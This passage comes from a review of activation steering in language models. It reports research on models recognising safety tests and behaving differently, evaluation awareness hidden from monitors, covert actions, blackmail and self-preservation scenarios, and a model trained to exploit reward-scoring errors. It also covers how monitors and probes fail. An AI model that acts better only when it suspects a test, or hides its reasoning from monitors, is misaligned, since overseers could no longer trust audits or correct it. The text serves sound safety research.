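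In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on neurons pushed outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5 7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of edit on the verb task, which used a direction that Liu and Chen trained while keeping it out of the main directions of variation. Hidden pathways therefore seem uncommon for ordinary edits on simple grammar tasks, although this check would miss pathways that keep each neuron within its normal range.

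### A shift in the odds

Steering might also work simply by making a certain kind of answer more likely. Bigelow and colleagues give this idea an exact form. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether various statements were things it would say, after up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant answered as, say, a psychopath or a moral nihilist would. If P is the probability of the answer that fits the persona, their equation is

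log(P / (1 − P)) = b + am + γNᵏ

Here b is the starting log-odds, m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. The constants a and γ set the size of the two effects, and k is below 1 because each further example adds less than the one before. With the invented values b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and k = 0.5, the equation gives these probabilities:

| Examples in the prompt | No steering | m = 1 | m = 2 |
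|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 16 | 11.9% | 50.0% | 88.1% |
| 36 | 50.0% | 88.1% | 98.2% |

Steering at m = 1 always adds 2 to the log-odds. That raises the probability by less than 2 percentage points with no examples, but by 38 points with 16 examples. A large change in behaviour may therefore come from a small shift in a model that was already close to its tipping point. Bigelow and colleagues used the equation to predict how many examples the model would need to reach that point at each steering strength, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed numbers.

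Adding a constant to the score of one answer produces the same S-shaped curve whatever the reason for the addition. Bigelow and colleagues also equate the probability of the persona with the probability of an answer that fits it. Their data therefore can't distinguish a model's belief about which character it is playing from a tendency to give that character's answers.

The persona's answer is "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, which does not fit the simplest deflationary account, that the edit pushes the model towards one word. A push towards "Yes" would make the persona's answer more likely on one half and less likely on the other, so it would not have the same effect as extra examples of the persona. The model must compute which answer fits the persona, and the edit must influence the answer through that computation.

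A prior belief should also affect more than one task. If steering raises the odds that the model is playing a psychopath, its answers should shift similarly when it predicts how its character would treat an injured colleague or chooses a description of that character. Researchers could test this by fitting the equation on the original questions and using it to predict the model's answers in these tasks. Accurate predictions would support the idea that the model uses a concept of the persona, while a shift confined to the original questions would support the deflationary account.

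The equation also applies only in some cases. It doesn't hold for very strong edits. Steering worked at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini.

### Straight edits through curved representations

Adding a fixed vector assumes that the same step has the same meaning everywhere, which is false if a model represents a concept along a curve. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle. Subtracting Monday from Tuesday gives a vector that turns Monday into Tuesday. Adding it to Friday gives a point closest to Thursday, because the days run in the opposite direction on the far side of the circle. The vector would fail a changed-task test for "one day later" even if the model used the circle perfectly.

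*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared moving activations along straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points between two averages, along either a straight line or the curve.

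Along the curve, the most probable answer passed through the intermediate days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes went to unrelated words. To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues calculated how far the model's answer probabilities strayed from those it produces without steering:

| Concept | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
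| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also searched for activations that would make the answer probabilities change in the natural order. The paths they found followed the fitted curve more closely than straight lines did. For days of the week, the fit (R²) was 0.77, against 0.42 for straight lines. This makes it less likely that the curve is a pattern in the activations with no influence on the output.

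Both kinds of edit begin and end at the same averages, so testing only the end points would have shown no difference between them. Wurgaft and colleagues edited layer 28 of 32, and every question about weekdays asked for a day. The curve may therefore describe the answer the model is about to give rather than a state it uses for further reasoning. A stronger test would edit the day earlier in the network and ask for something else about it, such as the first letter of its name. It is also unclear whether concepts without a natural order, such as refusal or honesty, have a comparable curve.

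*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still treats concepts as straight directions but allows them to overlap. Some overlap is unavoidable if a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. On this account, each prompt has its own best direction, which leads from the model's current state to a fluent reply that expresses the concept. A vector averaged over many prompts also has a component perpendicular to that direction, which may contain more of the target concept or more of its competitors. Steering can therefore succeed on one prompt and fail on another, even when the angle between the vector and the best direction is the same.

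Gao, Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers can estimate the size of this sideways component but can't predict whether it will help. This could explain why steering is unreliable on individual prompts. It also means the hypothesis could fit almost any single failure after the fact, so the evidence for it has to come from patterns across many prompts.

### A readable variable that steering does not move

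Sometimes researchers can read a variable clearly but get no useful effect by steering it. One example is the general truth direction, which barely changed factual answers. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, describe another, based on the finding that people tend to take riskier gambles after a loss that is still open, such as a fall in the price of shares they hold, than after a loss they have settled by selling.

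Walsh and Barkett used 756 pairs of prompts to compute the difference in mean activations between settled and open outcomes at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. The settled version had the higher reading along this direction 91% of the time in new pairs, and 81% of the time in prompts that asked for a bet or an investment choice. They then steered the model on 648 of these prompts, asking it for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk rating from 1 to 5.

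The median change in both the wager and the risk rating was zero at every steering strength. Steering raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs, whether it was towards "settled" or "open". Within pairs, differences in the reading were also almost uncorrelated with differences in the wager (0.07) or the risk rating (0.001).

Walsh and Barkett think it most likely that the direction tracks whether an outcome is settled but isn't connected to how the model chooses numbers. That would be unsurprising, because the models they tested without steering made larger wagers after settled losses, not smaller ones as people do. If Gemma doesn't use the distinction when it bets, steering along the direction should not change the bet.

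But the edit may also have failed to change the model's distinction between settled and open outcomes. Walsh and Barkett checked this by having the model classify each outcome as one or the other. Steering towards "settled" raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12.0%. Even without steering, the model was right just 52% of the time. Because the edit barely changed the model's answers when it was asked directly whether an outcome was settled, it is a poor test of whether that distinction influences the model's bets. The check also used a slightly different version of the direction and repeated the instructions in some prompts.

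The edit may also have been too weak. Without steering, matched betting prompts differed by an average of 137 units along the direction, and the prompts used to find the direction differed by an average of 417. The steering strengths ran from −50 to +150. Walsh and Barkett argue that even a weak edit should have had the opposite effect when they reversed its sign, but their only negative strength was −50, about a third of the smaller difference, and they edited only the final token at one layer. The experiment is good evidence that a distinction can be read along a direction without that direction steering the model's behavior, but weaker evidence that Gemma never uses the distinction.

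### Controls for each explanation

No single control covers all these explanations. The first eight rows below concern steering that appears to work, and the last two concern steering that fails.

| Control | Result to look for | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the vector with random directions of the same length, and with no steering | The chosen vector has a clearly larger effect on the concept | Any large edit would do |
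| Reverse the sign of the vector | The effect reverses | The edit causes a general disturbance, or the measure misses steering |
| Trace several effective vectors through later layers, and try them on a second task | They act through the same components and agree on both tasks | The vectors work through unrelated mechanisms |
| Remove the part of a patched direction that later weights ignore, then rescale the rest | Most of the effect remains | A varying but ignored part drives a silent one |
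| Force later neurons back into their normal range | Most of the effect remains | A hidden pathway drives neurons out of range |
| Repeat the edit at its natural scale | The effect shrinks but keeps its direction | The effect needs activations that real inputs never produce |
| Vary which answer the concept calls for | The output follows the concept, not the word | The edit favours a fixed answer |
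| Use the shift in odds from one task to predict another | The prediction holds | The edit adds a bias specific to the first task |
| Follow a curve through natural activations | The curved edit works where the straight one failed | The straight edit failed because the model doesn't use the variable |
| Ask the steered model directly about the variable | Its answer changes but the target behaviour does not | Steering failed because the edit was too weak or in the wrong place |

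## What steering supports in audits and safety claims

Developers audit a model before release to find out whether it has dangerous dispositions or hidden aims. They usually place it in invented situations, such as one where it could avoid replacement by blackmailing someone, and record what it does. Models have become good at noticing that these situations are invented, so auditors have begun to steer against that suspicion by weakening a direction labelled "this is a test" and checking whether the model behaves worse. How well the result predicts the model's behaviour in real use depends on what the edit changed.

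### Good behaviour in a suspected test

A model may behave well in a test because it always behaves well or because it recognises the test, and the transcripts look the same either way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent misuses passwords in 10% of the situations it doesn't recognise as tests and in none of those it does. If it recognises 80% of the auditors' scenarios as tests, the auditors will see misuse in 0.2 × 10% = 2% of runs, a fifth of the true rate. They can't correct for this unless they know how often the model recognises a test and how much that changes its behaviour.

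According to the online overview *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, saw more remarks about being tested from Meta's Muse Spark than from any earlier model. Muse Spark's reasoning mentioned Apollo by name and described some scenarios as "classic alignment honeypots", meaning traps that tempt a model to misbehave. Muse Spark also took covert actions, so a model that detects tests doesn't always behave well in them. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one leading model because the model's outputs referred so often to being tested.

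Researchers can measure how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour by editing the reasoning it writes. In an experiment described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, covert behaviour increased when researchers removed remarks about being tested and decreased when they inserted such remarks from other transcripts. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of open models in which similar edits had at most small effects on the answers. The talk also notes that deleting the remarks may leave the model's suspicion in place. Steering might affect suspicion that the model doesn't write down.

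### Weakening the "this is a test" direction

Hua and colleagues (2025) tried this on a model whose reaction to tests they had chosen. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Hua's team trained the model to write Python type hints (notes that specify what kind of data a variable holds) during tests but not in ordinary use. The model also learned to treat any contact with a fictional evaluation company as a test. Steering it towards "deployment", meaning ordinary use, made it write fewer type hints.

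Heidari and colleagues rebuilt the vector, which is a difference in means over 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt says something like "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Nothing in such prompts would favour or discourage type hints, so the edit probably worked through the link that training had created between tests and hints. Applying the same edit to a second model with the opposite habit, writing type hints only in real use, would make this a changed-task test. The edit should make that model write more type hints.

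Anthropic has run similar tests on its own models since Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the method in detail. Anthropic computed three vectors from matched prompts. The first contrasts an agent that recognises a test with one that doesn't, the second contrasts monitored outputs with unmonitored ones, and the third contrasts an agent that behaves differently when observed with one that doesn't.

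The researchers subtracted each vector at every layer while the model went through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. They used a strength of 0.1, which made the subtracted vector a tenth as long as the average activation in the middle layer. They chose this strength because it was roughly the highest that kept broken or odd replies negligible, so the edit may be larger or smaller than the change a real suspicion of being tested produces.

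For comparison, they steered with what they call random vectors, which came from sentence pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". These vectors are a fairer control than purely random directions because they come from real contrasts in meaning that have nothing to do with tests or safety.

Subtracting the test-related vectors from an early version of Mythos Preview made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. The largest change was in cooperation with users who wanted harmful help, while the control vectors had modest or non-significant effects. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it. Anthropic reports similar results for earlier models.

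### Suspicion of a test or readiness to refuse

The model may have helped more with harmful requests because it stopped suspecting a test, or because the edit weakened refusal directly. The train vectors can't be used to tell these explanations apart, since there is no reason to expect a contrast about trains to overlap with refusal. The results fit the second explanation rather well. Helping with misuse is largely a failure to refuse, whereas the model would have to protect itself or seek power on its own initiative, and those behaviours hardly changed.

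Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found direct evidence of such an overlap in QwQ-32B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They compared sentences in which the model said that it might be in a test with the rest of the same reasoning, and ranked the neurons inside its MLPs by how much their activity differed. Neuron j adds aⱼwⱼ to the residual stream, where aⱼ is its activity and wⱼ is a fixed vector. The researchers held 5,000 of these neurons at mⱼ, their average activity when the model was not mentioning a test. This changes the output of each MLP by

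Δ = Σ (mⱼ − aⱼ)wⱼ

Across several models and benchmarks, holding selected neurons reduced the share of runs that mentioned a test from between 12.6% and 51.8% to 1.4% or less. Holding the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect. In QwQ, refusals also fell, even in runs where the model had never mentioned a test. Mentions of a test accounted for only 4–10% of the fall in refusals.

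Feng and colleagues then repeated the edit after ablating the refusal direction from Δ. The model still rarely mentioned tests, but about half of the lost refusals returned. If the original edit had lowered refusals by 20 percentage points, the written remarks about tests would account for one or two of those points, and the component along the refusal direction would account for about ten.

Suspicion of a test could still account for some of those ten points. In the unedited model, the same neurons may respond to signs of a test and promote refusal, so that noticing a test makes the model refuse. Or they may be active whenever the model is being careful, for whatever reason. One of the neurons promotes the words "probe", "test" and "careful", which fits either explanation. Anthropic could check its vectors in the same way, by removing their component along a refusal direction before steering.

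An experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, shows a different problem with specificity. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered the model with sparse autoencoder features related to scheming, which increased its awareness of being tested. Features related to sycophancy increased it by a similar amount. Both effects could be real, since a model that is eager to please researchers may pay more attention to what they are testing. But an auditor who tried only the scheming features might have concluded that test awareness was a sign of scheming.

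### What models notice but do not mention

How often a model says it is being tested is a poor guide to how often it recognises a test. Donnelly and colleagues quote figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the share of interactions in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone counting only these unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model noticed fewer tests. Asking afterwards isn't conclusive either, because the question may prompt a suspicion that the model didn't have during the interaction.

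Anthropic therefore also reads the activations, using a method described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the descriptions have to carry information about the activation, but nothing in the training requires them to be true or easy to understand.

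In the Mythos Preview audit, Anthropic removed transcripts in which the scenario mentioned testing or monitoring. Of the model's remaining turns, 83.0% showed no awareness of a test, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness, which the model mostly did not mention. In one scenario, a user of an illegal online market asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model declined and reasoned about nuclear proliferation, but the description of its activations read "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

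Such a description might reflect the describing model's own judgment that the story is far-fetched. As a check, Anthropic applied the method to about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions and found signs of test awareness in only seven. This suggests that the method rarely gives false positives. But a coding session is much less dramatic than a uranium sale, and Anthropic accepts that false positives could be more common in real situations with higher stakes.

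Later models seem to be more aware of being tested. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions tests far more often than earlier ones did, and that its internal states appear largely to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic describes the effects on behaviour so far as modest. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) quotes figures showing that a judge found test awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures aren't comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which counts single turns and doesn't require the awareness to have influenced a choice. cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 card barely estimates how the awareness changed the model's behaviour,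 or even in which direction.

In open models, Heidari and colleagues found almost no relation between a probe's scores for test awareness and the awareness the models voiced in their writing. The probe separated benchmark questions from real users' messages in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But across 1,000 prompts designed to tempt models into lying, its rank correlation with voiced awareness never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction had a higher correlation.

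That result is weaker evidence against the probe than it appears, because the models rarely mentioned a test. In Olmo3-32B, only 6.1% of replies did, even counting faint mentions. If the probe had ranked all of those replies above the rest, the correlation would have been only about 0.41. In the Nemotron model, the share was 0.17%, so the highest possible correlation was about 0.07. The comparison with random directions is stronger evidence.

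Steering towards "test" made the models talk about tests more, by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. They may have done so without believing they were being tested. Steering with a vector computed from prompts about AI evaluators could make models mention evaluators as a topic, much as clamping the bridge feature made Claude mention the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Does the model represent the concept?

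Safety arguments draw several conclusions from concept directions, such as one for test awareness. The most basic is that the model represents the concept the direction is named after. A probe supports this if it still works on text where the concept appears without its likely substitutes, or the substitutes without the concept. For test awareness, that means real conversations that look like exam questions, and tests that look like real work. Behavioural tests can show that the model treats these two kinds of text differently, but not which internal state is responsible. Steering can connect the state to the behaviour if the output changes as it should when the concept is strengthened or weakened.

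A changed-task test is possible here too. Suppose an agent's instructions allow it to erase a database during test sessions but forbid this when real customers are using it. The session contains clear signs of a test, and without steering the agent erases the database when asked. If subtracting the "test" direction makes the model take the session for real, the agent should now decline. If the edit only weakens refusal, it should still erase the database. In Anthropic's audits, both effects would increase compliance, so a rise in compliance doesn't show which one occurred.

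### Will a monitor catch the behaviour?

A monitor is a probe or similar tool that runs while the model is in use and raises an alarm when a reading is high. The evidence it needs is a record of hits and false alarms on cases where the truth is known. With invented numbers, suppose that an agent sabotages its task in 100 of 10,000 sessions, and that a monitor flags 70% of those sessions and 5% of the rest:

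| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sessions with sabotage | 70 | 30 |
| 9,900 sessions without | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 70 of the 565 alarms, about 12%, are real. That may be acceptable if people can check every alarm, but not if the monitor shuts the agent down each time.

Steering adds little to a monitor's record of catching misbehaviour. If auditors create test cases by adding the direction that the monitor reads, the monitor will flag them. The cases have to come from a model that misbehaves by itself, or from one that researchers have trained to misbehave without steering. Steering can still help developers choose between candidate monitors, since a state that drives the behaviour is more promising to monitor than one that only accompanies it.

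It is hard to obtain examples in which a model is known to suspect a test without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues created some by training a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it judged a prompt to be a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared, using ten linear probes, 22 readings from a method that translates activations into likely words, and copies of the model trained to answer questions about activations. None consistently beat chance.

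The experiment mostly covers one kind of recognition. When told only that it belonged to the family of models that use the symbol, the trained model added it to 99.7% of its answers to the exam questions in MMLU, but to 5.0% of its answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench. The researchers also built all the tools on the original model, so some may have failed because training had moved the signal. Monitors could realistically face the same problem, since developers keep training their models. Cooney's lie detectors failed in a similar way when they were moved from models prompted to lie to models trained to lie.

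### Does suppressing the concept make the model safe?

Steering is the natural test of this claim because, unlike a probe or an ordinary behavioural test, it changes the state in question. The edit should reduce the bad behaviour in many situations, including ones unlike those that supplied the direction, without creating new problems. Testing one situation isn't enough. In emotion steering, for example, calming vectors reduced blackmail in one Claude model but increased destructive actions in another.

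*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) lists side effects that earlier studies found, including less coherent text, a trade-off between the target behaviour and general ability, and results that vary with the prompt. It notes that each existing benchmark covers only some of them. Steering must also leave the model able to understand its situation. Suppressing its "deception" direction might stop it from deceiving users but also from recognising fraud in their emails.

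The claim also applies only to the model with the edit switched on. If a developer audits a steered model and then releases an unsteered one, the audit provides little evidence about whether the released model is safe.

### Does a quiet direction rule the behaviour out?

A low reading is evidence that a behaviour is absent only to the extent that the monitor usually detects that behaviour. In the example above, 30 of the 9,435 sessions without an alarm involve sabotage, so a low reading reduces the chance of sabotage from 1% to about 0.3%. But the 70% hit rate came from known kinds of sabotage. If the monitor flags a new kind only 5% of the time, as often as it flags innocent sessions, a low reading leaves the chance at 1%.

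Steering can fairly easily refute the claim that a low reading on a direction means the model won't show the associated behaviour. If the behaviour continues after researchers ablate the direction, the model can produce it without that direction. Joad and colleagues found that many refusals of impossible or unclear requests continued after they ablated the direction for refusing unsafe requests. An auditor who took a low reading on that direction to mean that the model wouldn't refuse would often have been wrong.

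If ablation does stop the behaviour, that is weaker evidence, because other prompts may produce the same behaviour through a different mechanism. Auditors also need to know how well the monitor detected misbehaviour that occurred without steering, which no steering experiment can show.

### Does a steered test predict real use?

Auditors need this claim to hold when they steer against test awareness. The best evidence would come from comparing a model's behaviour in steered tests with its unsteered behaviour in similar real situations. Hua and colleagues could come close to this because they had decided how their model should behave outside tests. For an ordinary model, developers would have to compare steered tests with records of real use, and the most serious kinds of misbehaviour may be too rare to appear in those records.

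Unlike probes and ordinary tests, steering shows how a model behaves in the same scenario when it is less suspicious that it is being tested. But the rate of bad behavior measured under steering is neither a lower nor an upper limit on the rate in real use. The model will behave better than in real use if some suspicion remains, and worse if the steering also weakens refusal.

A model might also notice the edit and infer that it is being tested. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven chat models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations. On concepts not used in training, the best model detected 95.5% of the vectors and named the concept for 71.2%, with no false alarms on unedited inputs. They conclude that auditors shouldn't assume steering goes undetected. However, the models had been trained for this task, and detecting the vector didn't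 help them resist it. They were easier to steer than the original models.

### Audits with a planted aim

A fair way to compare auditing tools is to plant a hidden aim in a model and see which tools help people find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score replies during training. They gave the model to four teams who didn't know its aim, and three of them found it. In the paper's summary, Marks and colleagues credit sparse autoencoders, attacks that provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data, but not steering.

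Reading activations also worked well in a later audit of this type. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents that could read the model's activations as text outperformed those with the comparison tools, and they could succeed even without the model's training data.

Steering has had less success with planted flaws, and it did much less than fine-tuning to make Anthropic's deliberately dishonest models honest. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for also has no obvious contrast to compute a vector from. Steering seems more useful later in an audit, once the auditor suspects the model has a particular aim and wants to know whether the state they have found affects its behavior.

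### How laboratories rate these tools

Anthropic uses readings of its models' internals more than it did two years ago. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why the company's interpretability team has moved from seeking a full account of neural networks towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text is proving workable, and Anthropic now includes tools based on it in the monitors it runs on deployed models. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

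Such monitors are becoming more necessary because models' written reasoning is less informative than it used to be. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Anthropic is also cautious about particular tools. Its difference-in-means probe for test awareness in Mythos Preview was "somewhat noisy" and agreed only weakly with the text descriptions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, based partly on its alignment assessments, that severe misalignment throughout its models is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. One limitation it lists is that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

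In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team says it has shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, cites Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one of the cases that influenced the team's shift.

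### Is a dependable effect enough?

On this practical view, an auditor can use steering without deciding what a direction represents, just as doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. If weakening a direction reliably brings out misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss, it hardly matters whether the direction stands for "test", "someone is watching" or something with no everyday name. Waiting to settle that question could delay the use of a helpful tool for years, and in the meantime developers would release models after weaker audits.

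This argument is persuasive when steering reveals bad behavior. If a steered model copies its own weights to an outside server, the auditors have a transcript to investigate. They can look for similar actions in the unsteered model and check the training data for a cause, and none of this depends on the vector's label.

The argument is weaker when an audit finds nothing bad. Doctors could depend on aspirin because they had seen it work in many people like their next patient. An auditor's next case is a new model, tested in situations chosen because nobody knows how it will behave, so past success has to carry over to unfamiliar inputs. A claim about what a direction represents implies how steering along it will work on those inputs. If the direction represents "this is a test", weakening it should expose whatever the model holds back during tests, including kinds of behaviour no one has yet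 seen. If the direction mostly makes the model readier to refuse, weakening it will produce more help with misuse and little change in self-preservation, which is what Anthropic found in Mythos Preview. In that case, the small change in self-preservation would be almost no evidence of what the model would do if it believed the threat was real.
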